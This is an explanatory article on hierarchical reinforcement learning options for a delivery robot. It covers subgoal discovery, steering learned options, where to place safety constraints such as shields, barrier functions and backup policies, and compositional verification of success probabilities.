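With spare options, the agent's score improved greatly while the individual options stayed as bad as before, so an engineer who looked only at the score would have thought the options were improving. Repairing an option directly worked better than adding spares. When Liu and Jing made a single option act at random one time in ten during the second half of training, its journeys averaged 55 steps with exploration switched off, compared with 307 without the random actions.

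### What counts as a good subgoal

Option-critic judges an option only by the return it brings. Many other methods of option discovery first decide what a good subgoal looks like and then train a sub-policy to reach it. Klissarov and colleagues group discovery methods by whether they learn from the agent's own experience, from recorded behaviour or with help from a foundation model, such as a large language model. The main families look for different things:

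| Family | What it treats as a good subgoal | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck methods | A state that many routes pass through | A doorway |
| Spectral methods | A distant state that random movement seldom reaches | The far end of a corridor |
| Sequentially composable options | A state where another option can take over | A spot from which docking works |
| Empowerment methods | Outcomes the agent can reliably bring about and tell apart | Different corners of a room |
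| Learning from recordings | The end of a segment that recurs in the data | The usual stopping place beside a desk |
| Foundation models | A step that the model judges useful | "Go to the lift" |

*Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* looks for stretches of behaviour shared by the solutions to several tasks. There must be more tasks than options, because otherwise the agent could learn a complete solution to each task as its own option.

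An explicit subgoal lets an engineer check whether an option has succeeded. If the robot's option for reaching a doorway stops in the middle of a room, it has failed. But none of these criteria measures whether a subgoal is safe. The top of a staircase is a bottleneck, just as a doorway is, so a method that looks for bottlenecks could select it as a subgoal.

### Options inside a pretrained model

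A model that has learned to imitate purposeful behaviour may already contain something like options. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The experts visited coloured cells in a set order, either by moving on a 7-by-7 grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings did not include the experts' goals or rewards.

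Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to infer the experts' goals from the grid model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A simple classifier identified the expert's current subgoal, out of four, with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. Guessing would give 25%.

Next, they froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it by changing its activations halfway through. The change depends on a short code z, which the metacontroller updates at every step:

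z = β × (newly proposed code) + (1 − β) × (previous code)

The metacontroller keeps its current code when β is near 0 and replaces it when β is near 1, so the code acts as a sub-policy and β as its termination condition. The metacontroller learned by predicting the experts' actions. It had access to each whole recording, including later steps, but a penalty limited how much information the codes could carry. Although the metacontroller received no subgoal labels, β settled near 0 or 1, and the code changed when the experts changed subgoals.

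Finally, a new policy that saw only the past learned to choose the codes by reinforcement learning. It chose again only when β signalled a switch. The tasks combined subgoals in longer, unfamiliar sequences, twelve cells long on the grid, and rewarded the agent only for completing the whole sequence. Choosing individual actions from the pretrained model would have succeeded about once in a million attempts. The new method reached a high success rate on both the grid and the robot, while ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier hierarchical method failed to learn within a million episodes.

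Two altered versions failed in ways that resemble option-critic's collapses. One had to choose a new code at every step, and succeeded occasionally at the start but could not learn from those successes. In the other, the base model trained together with the metacontroller instead of staying frozen. With most settings, this version switched once at the beginning and then kept the same code, and its success rate stayed near zero. Freezing the lower level preserved the hierarchy here, though Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their tasks were small and controlled.

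### Setting limits afterwards

Unlike cross-room, an option that the agent learned by maximising return has no target for an engineer to check. If a log shows that such an option ran for forty steps and stopped beside a desk, the engineer has to infer from its past behaviour where it should run, how long it should take and where it should stop. Further training can make those inferences out of date. Option-critic also lets every option start anywhere, which Bacon and colleagues called perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work.

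People can sometimes name learned options after seeing them in use. In the submarine game Seaquest, Bacon and colleagues found that one of two options had specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. In Riemer and colleagues' 16-option agent, 77% of one option's use was in the game Atlantis. Their agent with an extra level of hierarchy scored higher, but its options would be harder to label this way. Among its seven most-used options, a single game accounted for 15% of an option's use on average, compared with 41% in the 16-option agent. A name also only summarises past behaviour, so an option called "up" might do something else in a situation nobody has seen.

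Engineers can test whether an option's name fits by activating the option and watching what happens. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had led the robot to a particular colour and inserted them in new situations. The robot then reached that colour 36% of the time, up from 23%. For a move between two colours that never appeared in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore influence where the robot goes, but most attempts still failed, so they are too unreliable to use as a safety control.

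*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tries to make steering more reliable in robot models that also process language. Its method finds neurons associated with words such as "left" and "up", then keeps adjusting their activations as the robot moves.

People may be able to read an agent's internal state without being able to control it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of a model's activations predicted how settled the agent was on its next action with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But steering the activations towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. The experiment covered only certain layers and directions, so other interventions might work better.

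Engineers can also restrict an option without understanding it, by adding a time limit or a handwritten initiation set. Safe Option-Critic instead builds a safety penalty into training. An outside limit is probably the most dependable of these measures because no one has to interpret the option correctly. But it may have side effects if some options have been making up for flaws in others. If option 3 is the only one that works near the stairs, barring it from that area means a faulty option will run there, so the engineer has to test the whole set again after each restriction.

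## Placing safety constraints in the hierarchy

To keep the delivery robot off the stairs, a designer can change what the whole agent learns to maximise, restrict the options or subgoals the controller can choose, limit the commands a sub-policy can issue, or add a check on each command just before the motors carry it out. Where the designer places the rule affects how quickly it takes effect, how far ahead it accounts for danger, and whether it still works when the controller makes a bad decision.

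### In the training objective

*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) was an early attempt to build safety into options while the agent learns them. It adds a penalty for unpredictable results to the option-critic's usual aim of raising expected return. The penalty depends on the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the value the agent expected from an action and the value it then observed:

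δ = r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o, a)

As in intra-option learning, U(s′, o) is the value of arriving in s′ with option o running. The agent maximises

J = expected value of [ Q(s₀, o₀) − ψδ² ]

where s₀ and o₀ are the starting state and first option, δ is the error on the first action, and ψ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the agent's values are accurate, δ averages zero, so the average of δ² is its variance.

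Jain and colleagues tested this in a version of the four-rooms grid where one hallway contained frozen cells. Ordinary cells gave a reward of 0, while frozen cells gave a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to avoid the frozen cells. But with ψ = 0.1, a first move onto one carries a penalty of 0.1 × 15² = 22.5, while reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. The penalty applies only to the start of each run, but the runs started in random cells, so it affected much of the grid.

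In the journal version, *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), the penalty made returns less variable across 50 training runs. The agent trained with it favoured the hallway without frozen cells, while the ordinary option-critic used both hallways about equally. With a well-chosen weight ψ, the penalty also helped in three Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, ψ = 0.10 raised the average score from 2,285 to 2,711 and cut the standard deviation from 757 to 599. In Q\*Bert, ψ = 0.05 raised the score slightly, from 16,881 to 17,642, and nearly halved the standard deviation. But ψ = 0.15 reduced the Q\*Bert score to 1,478, because an agent that avoids too much uncertainty stops exploring.

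The penalty's main weakness is that it measures unpredictability rather than harm. If falling down the stairs always gives a reward of −20, the agent learns to predict that reward and the penalty is zero. A reward that is higher than expected is penalized as much as one that is lower by the same amount. The penalty also affects only how the sub-policies choose actions. Jain and colleagues show that it drops out of the update for the termination conditions, and their controller still picks options by expected return. After training, nothing in the agent checks for danger, so its safety in a new situation depends on what it learned.

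### Weighing options by their safety

A shield blocks or replaces choices it rates as unsafe, or makes them less likely, before the agent carries them out. An earlier kind, the probabilistic logic shield, uses written rules and sensor readings to calculate the probability that the next action is safe, but it looks only a step or so ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* extends this calculation to whole options.

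Let p(s, a) be the probability, according to the rules, that action a is safe in state s. An option runs safely only if every step is safe, so the safety S(s, o) of option o started in state s is the expected value of the product of p over its steps. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the states and actions, the safety of each step is independent of the others.

Small risks add up over a long option. If the cross-room option runs for 24 seconds at ten commands a second, and each command is safe with probability 0.999, the whole run is safe with probability 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 0.79. A shield that checks commands one at a time would detect a risk of only 0.1% at each check.

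To get a recursive formula, we separate the option's first step from the rest. The first action is safe with probability p(s, a) and takes the robot to s′. There the option stops with probability β(s′), in which case it has no more steps to go wrong. Otherwise it continues, and the remaining steps are all safe with probability S(s′, o). Therefore

S(s, o) = expected value of p(s, a) × [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) S(s′, o) ]

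The agent doesn't need a model of its environment to estimate this. After each step it moves its estimate towards the value that the step suggests:

S(s, o) ← S(s, o) + α { p(s, a) × [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) S(s′, o) ] − S(s, o) }

Suppose the current estimate is 0.95, the action was safe with probability 0.98, the option is certain to continue, and the estimate for the next state is 0.90. The new evidence is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.943.

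The paper proves that the recursive equation has exactly one solution if every option has a maximum duration. If that maximum is N steps, applying the equation N times reaches the solution from any starting guess. An option that stops with a constant probability at every step has no maximum duration unless the episode itself has a time limit. The solution doesn't depend on how the controller chooses options, so the agent can learn it from runs collected under any controller. This helps contain errors because a bad controller can leave too little data for some estimates but doesn't change their correct values. Those values do depend on the sub-policies, which the paper assumes are already fixed.

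When an option stops and hands off control, the formula scores it as fully safe from that point on, whatever state it leaves behind. If cross-room stops at the top of the stairs while the robot is still rolling forward, its score doesn't include the fall that follows.

The shield multiplies the controller's probability for each option, Π(o | s), by that option's safety and rescales the results so they sum to 1:

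Π⁺(o | s) = S(s, o) Π(o | s) / Σ S(s, o′) Π(o′ | s)

Suppose the controller gives a risky option a probability of 0.6 and a safer one 0.4, and their safety values are 0.5 and 0.99. The products are 0.30 and 0.396, which normalize to new probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. The agent still picks the risky option 43% of the time, and the chance of an unsafe run only falls from about 30% to 22%. If the controller had given the risky option a probability of 0.99, the shield would have lowered it only to 0.98. If every available option had a safety value of 0.1, the shield would change nothing. A designer who wants a firm limit would need to add a minimum safety value below which the controller can't select an option.

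The experiments used LogiCity, a simulated city where an agent drives across a grid to a fixed goal. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The large map, 43 cells on each side, also had a military zone that was always off limits, so the safe route required a long detour. The smaller stochastic map simulated inertia by making the car repeat its previous move 30% of the time. Four ready-made options drove the car to the next intersection in each direction. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with 10 random seeds.

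On the large map, only two of the five comparison methods consistently learned to reach the goal. One chose among the same options with no safety mechanism, and the other used a Lagrangian penalty, whose weight rises while violations exceed a set limit. With a shield that learned its safety estimates during training, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than the agent with no safety mechanism and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian one. With estimates learned beforehand, it committed almost none. Those estimates had to come from recorded driving, so some of the risk may have moved to an earlier stage.

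In the tuning runs, it was hard to get the same result from penalties alone. Lagrangian agents that reliably reached the goal on the large map broke the rules roughly 770 to 860 times during training. Stricter settings reduced this to about 210, but then the agents never reached the goal. Even a small fixed penalty of 0.1 per violation, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, kept the agent from learning the route.

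On the stochastic map, the option shield had 98% fewer violations than a one-step shield when it learned its safety estimates beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned them during training. Inertia probably explains much of this difference. When the car is in a cell next to a pedestrian, the one-step rules may rate a turn as safe, but 30% of the time the car repeats its last move instead and hits the pedestrian. An option's safety estimate includes that risk before the car sets off. The two agents differed in more than their shields, since the one-step agent chose individual moves and had no ready-made options. But the option shield also beat methods that used the same options, with 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent even when it learned its estimates during training.

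All of these results assume correct rules and noise-free sensors. Moves also always worked on the large map, so each step there was clearly safe or unsafe. An option that led into the military zone scored close to zero, and the shield could almost eliminate it from the controller's choices. Reweighting is weakest for intermediate scores like those in the example above, and a real robot with imperfect sensors would produce many of them.

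### Constraining the subgoals

If the controller issues subgoals instead of picking from a list of options, a designer can constrain those subgoals. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* does this with a second signal, the cost, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. The designer sets a budget d for the total cost of an episode.

A neural network called the cost model learns to predict whether a proposed subgoal is in a safe place. On its own, this wasn't enough. The controller learned to choose subgoals that were safe in themselves but lay behind obstacles, leaving the low-level policy to find a way around. The method therefore also estimates Q_c, the total cost the agent should expect until the end of the episode if it chooses a given subgoal. The controller's training objective subtracts λQ_c, and the weight λ changes as follows:

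λ ← max(0, λ + Q_c − d)

Suppose the budget is 5 and λ starts at 0. If the controller's chosen subgoal has an expected cost of 7, λ rises to 2, and each unit of expected cost then counts as much as two units of lost reward. If the expected cost later falls to 4, λ drops to 1. This rule penalizes danger very little until the controller has exceeded the budget, so it does not protect against the first accidents. The method also begins with 30,000 random steps in the environment to train its models, which would be unacceptable on a real robot near stairs.

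The route to a safe subgoal can still be dangerous, as when the robot crosses the stairwell on its way somewhere else. The method therefore trains the low-level policy with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It simulates the policy heading for the subgoal, picks one future step at random, and rewards the policy if the predicted state at that step looks safe. Checking every simulated step made training less stable, because prediction errors built up and the learning signal could grow out of control over 10 to 20 steps.

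Over many samples, this makes the average step safer, but a run can still have a high average safety if it includes a single disaster. An imagined run of 20 steps with one collision has an average safety of 0.95, while the product used in option shielding would be 0. The collision still counts against the policy, but only as much as any other unsafe step.

On long navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded more often than earlier safe-learning methods and stayed within its cost budget across random seeds. This is good evidence that constrained subgoals can work where flat safe agents struggle. But the limit applies to expected total cost, so it allows some unsafe states by design, and the networks that estimate this cost may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

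### Limits inside the sub-policies

A constraint inside a sub-policy applies to every command it issues, whichever option the controller selected. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, built such constraints into driving skills for groups of vehicles, using control barrier functions. A barrier function b(s) measures the safety margin, such as the distance to the next car beyond a required minimum. The state is safe while b is at least 0. In a simple version, every command must satisfy

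db/dt ≥ −κb

where db/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and κ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when there is little of it left. If κ is 0.5 per second, a car with a margin of 4 metres may close in at up to 2 metres per second. With a margin of 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and with no margin the car may not get any closer.

Each vehicle in Ahmad and colleagues' system has five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, changing lanes to the left, and changing lanes to the right. A skill ends when it reaches its target or runs out of time. At each step, an optimiser finds the command that best serves the skill while satisfying all the barrier conditions. Training adjusts the weights on the optimiser's objectives and some barrier settings, including the size of the safety regions, but it can't switch the conditions off.

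Ahmad and colleagues prove that a vehicle that starts in a safe state and always satisfies these conditions will stay safe. The proof does not depend on how well the controller chooses, so the guarantee should hold even for a terrible controller. But it requires an accurate model of how the vehicle moves, and there must always be a command that satisfies every condition, which may not be the case for a car boxed in on all sides.

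They tested the method on five simulated road layouts with 15 to 40 vehicles each. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The best of the earlier methods succeeded 85% of the time on the roundabout and between 11% and 75% elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced or weakened parts of their own system to see what each contributed:

| Layout | Full system | Controller picks skills at random | Road-edge limits randomly off half the time | Skills without barrier functions |
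|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Intersection | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Roundabout | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Tollgate | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0 |

The random controller is a direct test of whether the skills contain a controller's mistakes, and they do so to a large extent. Most vehicles still arrived safely, whereas almost none did without barrier functions, even with a trained controller. (That last version used a different kind of low-level controller, so the barriers may not account for the whole difference.)

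If the guarantee had held in full, random choices would have slowed journeys without causing crashes. On the bottleneck layout, about a third of vehicles failed. Some may have got stuck and timed out, since the success rate doesn't separate timeouts from crashes. Others may have failed because the barriers relied on a simplified model of a car while the simulator used a full physics engine, or because no command satisfied every condition. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using more robust barrier functions when the model is uncertain.

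The limits also seem to hold when the skills are reused on other road layouts. Ahmad and colleagues trained the skills at the intersection, then used them with a new controller on the merging and roundabout layouts. Vehicles succeeded 96% of the time on both, compared with 99% with skills trained on those layouts.

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, put limits in all three parts of an option. Their options change speed by 2 metres per second, change lanes, hold the current course or brake in an emergency. The safety rule compares stopping distances. A car travelling at speed v with maximum braking b needs v²/2b to stop, so a following car is safe if

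gap + (leader's stopping distance) − (follower's stopping distance) > minimum gap

and the current gap also exceeds the minimum. Suppose both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second the follower needs 90 metres to stop, and at 20 metres per second the leader needs 40. If the gap is 60 metres, the cars would stop 10 metres apart. If it is 50 metres, they would touch.

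The controller can start a manoeuvre only if its target speed and position pass this test. The option repeats the test at every step and ends as soon as the test fails. If another car moves into the target lane halfway through a lane change, the option returns control at once. Unlike the interruption test described earlier, this rule doesn't depend on value estimates. The option's policy also keeps each command within safe bounds.

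De Cooman and Suykens trained ten agents for each of four designs, and none crashed during training or evaluation. One design was a flat agent with the same braking limits, so those limits were enough to prevent crashes without a hierarchy. The options made the driving more consistent, with lane changes that took about five seconds each, while the flat agent's were often abrupt. They also let an observer see which manoeuvre the car was performing.

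The simulated highway was a fairly easy test of the rule. The other cars followed fixed policies, and the rule assumes that every car can brake equally hard. The agent checks a lane change as if its own car were already in the new lane and everything else had stayed where it was. This prediction is rough for a manoeuvre that lasts five seconds, although repeating the check at every step corrects some of the error.

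### A check below both levels

If a designer doesn't trust either level, or can't change them, a separate program can check each action after the agent chooses it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, puts such a program, called a shield, between a learned controller and a simulated electricity grid. The controller proposes actions such as disconnecting a line or changing a generator's output. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would exceed its load limit. It then searches a small set of actions known to relieve overloads and picks the safe one that differs from the proposal in the fewest controls.

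In 30 test episodes on a small grid, with a maximum length of 200 steps, the results were:

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, no shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | 1,820 |
| Trained, with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | 2,412 |
| Random proposals, with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | 611 |

The shield helped a trained agent but couldn't make up for a bad one. With random proposals, episodes failed about halfway through on average, even though the shield checked every action. These figures don't support Malik's description of safety as an invariant that holds regardless of policy quality. Even the trained agent with a shield averaged fewer than 200 steps, so some of its episodes ended early too. A one-step check can approve a series of actions that each look harmless but together bring the grid to a state where every available action overloads a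 line.

The controller's foresight appears to fill part of this gap. In 20 further episodes, Malik forced a line out of service. The flat agent without a shield failed within 50 steps on average. With the shield, it lasted longer, but the shield often had to override its actions. A hierarchical agent with the shield consistently lasted the full episode and needed few corrections.

If the shield starts rejecting many more proposals than usual, engineers know that something above it has gone wrong, possibly before any damage occurs. They can see where to start looking if a log records each rejected proposal and the option that was running at the time. Without such a log, a sub-policy could deteriorate unnoticed because the shield keeps correcting it.

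### Switching to a trusted backup

Rejecting an action is only useful if the agent has a safer one available. Option shielding doesn't provide one, since it can only redistribute probability among the controller's existing options. De Cooman and Suykens include an emergency option that can start in any state. It brakes as hard as the safety limits allow and tries to hold the vehicle's position in the lane. It lasts a single step, so the controller can choose again immediately.

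*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* describes a related approach called model-predictive shielding, which looks ahead at each step and switches to a safe backup policy if it can't certify the proposed action. The switch has to come early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards the stairs at 1 metre per second and its backup policy is to brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. At ten commands a second, it travels 10 centimetres per command. If it is 55 centimetres from the edge, another ordinary command would leave it with 45 centimetres, which is too little to stop, so the shield has to switch now.

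The shield should therefore allow an action only if the backup would still work from wherever that action leads. If the robot starts in a state where the backup works, it always has a safe way out, however bad the controller and sub-policies are. The designer has to trust the backup, the prediction and the switch, but nothing that the agent learned. De Cooman and Suykens' braking rule follows the same logic, but uses a formula for stopping distance instead of a simulation.

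The shield's main weakness is that its prediction can be wrong. If the floor has just been mopped and the robot can brake only half as hard, it needs a full metre to stop, and the shield switches to the backup too late. A designer can assume poor grip everywhere, but the robot will then brake more often than it needs to. The backup must also end somewhere safe, so a robot blocking a fire door may have to back out of the doorway before it stops.

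### Reaction time and foresight

These methods differ in when they can act, how far ahead they look and how much they depend on the controller:

| Where the constraint sits | When it acts | How far ahead it looks | If the controller chooses badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | During training only | Depends on what the agent has learned | Nothing intervenes |
| Choice of option | When an option starts | To the end of that option | Risky options become less likely |
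| Choice of subgoal | During training, through the choices it teaches | To the end of the episode, by estimate | No separate check |
| Inside the sub-policy | At every step | As far as its margin or stopping rule covers | Limits on commands still apply |
| Below both levels | At every step | One step in Malik's shield | An action it rejects is replaced if a safe one exists |

Suppose someone steps out of an office while the robot is partway through a 24-second run across a room. A shield over the choice of option acts only when the controller chooses an option, so it can't respond until the run ends, but a barrier function or a check on each command can respond within a tenth of a second. Now suppose the controller is about to send the robot through a door that locks behind it, with too little charge to find another way back. The fast checks allow every motor command on the way because each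 one is harmless. The option's safety score may also be high, because the battery runs out only after the option ends. Of these methods, only an estimate of cost over the whole episode could detect the danger, and only if the agent had learned about such doors.

A designer will therefore probably want both a slow, predictive check and a fast one close to the motors, but the two can interfere. Suppose cross-room has a safety score of 0.5 near the stairs, and the designer then adds a barrier function that stops the robot before the edge. The option may now be safe, but the controller will keep avoiding it until the score is updated. The opposite case is more dangerous. If the agent learned its scores with the barrier in place and an engineer later loosens it, the controller will keep choosing options that are no longer safe. The agent has to relearn the higher-level scores whenever the lower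 limits change.

The layers may also fail together. If the robot's laser scanner can't detect a glass door, the option shield, the barrier function and the backup's stopping rule will all treat the path ahead as clear. Another rule that uses the same scanner wouldn't help, but a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels on contact would at least limit the force of the collision.

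## Checking that reliable parts make a reliable whole

An engineer who has tested cross-room and open-door separately will want to know how often a whole delivery succeeds, preferably without testing every route through the building. Klissarov and colleagues describe two properties of subtasks that make this plausible. Subtasks are modular if an agent can reuse a solution without regard to how it works, and compositional if it can combine solutions to solve larger tasks. Neither property guarantees that test results for the parts carry over to the whole. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural-network policies a major barrier to deployment. A method that needed guarantees only for small parts would therefore be valuable.

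### When success probabilities multiply

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, work with options that have an entry set (the initiation set), an exit set and a time limit. Their guarantee has two requirements. From every state in its entry set, each sub-policy must reach its exit set in time with at least some probability p. Its exit set must also lie entirely inside the entry set of whichever sub-policy runs next. A chain of n calls then satisfies

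P(all n calls succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

These bounds can be multiplied even if the calls aren't independent. Suppose cross-room has succeeded and open-door is about to start. The robot is somewhere in open-door's entry set, and its exact position may depend on what happened during cross-room's run. But open-door succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every position in that set, so its average success probability is also at least p₂, however likely each position is. The chance that both calls succeed is therefore at least p₁ × p₂, and the same argument covers every later call.

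In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) prove this for every sequence of calls that reaches the goal and add up the results, so the guarantee also covers a controller that varies its route.

The bound falls quickly as the chain gets longer:

| Success per call, at least | Ten calls, at least | A hundred calls, at least |
|---|---|---|
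| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 |
| 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.606 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

To reach 0.95 over ten calls, each call needs a success probability of about 0.995. Over a hundred calls, it needs about 0.9995.

These figures are pessimistic for a robot that can try again, because Neary and colleagues end the task at the first timeout. If open-door works 90% of the time and the robot can always back away and try once more, its success rate rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Retrying requires an option that can start from the state the robot is in after the timeout, and a robot wedged against a door may not have one.

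### Finishing the task and causing harm

A failed delivery may mean a late parcel or a robot that has fallen down the stairs. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) uses a reach-avoid specification, which requires the robot, with at least a given probability, to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. Timeouts and unsafe states both count as failures, so a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.904 over ten calls allows harm in up to 9.6% of deliveries.

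A designer can get a much tighter limit on harm by bounding it separately from failure to finish. If each call causes harm with probability at most 0.0001 from any state where it might start, ten calls cause harm with probability at most 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, even if the calls aren't independent. But the per-call limit has to cover more starting states than the bound on finishing does, because whatever runs after a timeout, even an emergency stop, could cause harm from the state the robot is left in.

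The two bounds also reward different behaviour. A robot that never moves might have an excellent harm bound but would never deliver a parcel. In one of Neary and colleagues' experiments, a sub-policy earns 1 for reaching its exit and 0 otherwise, and touching lava ends the attempt. Touching lava therefore earns the same as running out of time, and an agent that meets a target of 0.95 could touch lava in as many as 5% of its runs.

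### Working out what each part must achieve

Neary and colleagues also derive a requirement on each part from a requirement on the whole task. They build a high-level model, a small decision process that merges states from which the same sub-policies can start. Each action in the model is a sub-policy c, which leads to its exit with probability p_c and otherwise to a single failure state.

An optimiser then searches for the smallest total of the p_c values that would let some controller reach the goal with the required probability. These values become the requirements for training. The algorithm trains the sub-policy furthest below its requirement, estimates its success rate and solves the optimisation problem again. If a sub-policy has used up its training budget, its latest estimated success rate becomes the upper limit on its p_c.

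One test of this approach used a grid labyrinth with 12 sub-policies, where actions went wrong 10% of the time and the agent had to reach the goal with probability 0.95. The shortest route used four sub-policies and passed through rooms containing lava. After 600,000 training steps, the optimiser required a success probability of 0.97 from two of these sub-policies and close to 1 from the other two. It required nothing from most of the remaining eight, so the agent spent no time training them.

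The sub-policy for one of the lava rooms used its full budget of 500,000 steps and reached a success probability of only 0.88, which ruled out the route even if every other part had been perfect. The optimiser switched to a longer route around the lava that used five other sub-policies. Each was required to reach 0.99, giving a product of 0.951. Once they met these requirements, the whole agent passed 0.95.

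The agent needed fewer than 2 million training steps, compared with about 30 million for a flat agent. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because only the hierarchical agent knew the entry and exit sets in advance. The method also worked when the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings. In that test the lava room's sub-policy did better, at 0.94, but the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, and the agent again went around the room.

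Another experiment reused sub-policies across four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the agent had already trained every sub-policy it needed. Before the agent had taken a step there, the model predicted that the new combination would meet the 0.95 requirement. An engineer would hope for this benefit from testing parts separately, but it assumes that a room behaves the same way wherever it appears.

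### Test averages and the worst starting state

The guarantee depends on each sub-policy's success rate from its worst starting state. Neary and colleagues estimated the average success rate instead, from 300 runs that started at random points in the entry set. Their predictions of the whole agent's performance closely matched the measured results, so the averages were good enough for planning in these labyrinths. The researchers call these estimates rough, especially in a continuous version where each entry set contains infinitely many states.

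An option can have a high average success rate and still make the whole task fail. If open-door has 100 starting states and always succeeds from 99 of them but never from the other one, tests from random starting states give it a success rate of about 0.99. But if cross-room always stops in the one state where open-door fails, every delivery fails.

Even an average success rate takes many runs to establish. If a sub-policy succeeds in all 300 tests, an engineer can be 95% confident only that its average success rate is above about 0.99. Establishing the 0.995 needed for a chain of ten, at the same confidence, takes nearly 600 runs without a failure. If the chain uses ten different sub-policies and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all ten estimates at once, each sub-policy needs about 1,030 failure-free runs. These tests would still leave the worst starting state unknown.

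A mathematical proof can cover every starting state. Lutz and colleagues use a certificate, a function C that assigns each state a non-negative number. To prove a success probability of at least ρ, C must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. In every state outside the target where C is below 1/(1 − ρ), C must also fall on average at the next step.

If ρ is 0.88, C is at least 8.33 in unsafe states. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and tends to fall has at most a 1 in 8.33 chance, or 0.12, of ever climbing that high. The robot also can't wander forever, because C would have to keep falling and it can't go below zero. So the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.88.

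The certificate is itself a neural network. A verification program divides the state space into small cells and checks the conditions for all the states in each cell. This is much stronger evidence than a test average, but it needs a model of how the robot moves and a lot of computation. In experiments where the state was only a position on a flat floor, finding a certificate from scratch took about 15 minutes on average. A robot with an arm and a camera has a far larger state space.

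### Hand-offs that drift

The robot may hardly ever reach the worst starting state. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues therefore measure each sub-policy only from the states where the earlier ones leave the robot. Their method, DiRL, starts from a task written in a small formal language, such as "achieve doorway, then achieve desk, ensuring no stairs" for the delivery robot. It turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are subtasks.

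DiRL trains the sub-policies in order, starting each one from the states where the earlier ones ended, and gives each edge a weight of −log P, where P is its measured success rate. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this product is a lower bound on the probability that the whole path succeeds. In a 16-room environment, DiRL learned long sequences of subtasks on which all the earlier methods they tried failed.

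The disadvantage is that each measurement depends on the sub-policies that ran earlier. Suppose cross-room always reaches the door but parks at a bad angle 5% of the time. Open-door succeeds with probability 0.999 from a good angle and 0.80 from a bad one, so its measured success rate is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.989. An engineer then retrains cross-room to drive faster, and it now parks at a bad angle 40% of the time. Open-door's success rate drops to 0.919, even though open-door hasn't changed and cross-room still passes its own tests.

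The worst-case figure of 0.80 would still have held after the retraining. Neary and colleagues' condition also detects a larger drift, because cross-room counts as having failed whenever it ends outside its exit set. But the drift goes unnoticed if the exit test doesn't check the robot's angle.

Skill chaining tries to prevent such mismatches by building each option to end where another can start. One way to repair a chain is to redraw the regions where its parts meet. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, do this with AutoSpec, which works on top of methods like DiRL. When a sub-policy's success rate is too low, AutoSpec studies its successful and failed runs and tries a series of changes. They tested each change on a task built to need it:

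| Problem | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target region is a trap | Remove the part that runs don't reach | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Add the area around past failures to the forbidden states | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one sub-policy | Add a waypoint halfway | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting states | Keep only the starting states that work | 40% | 80% |

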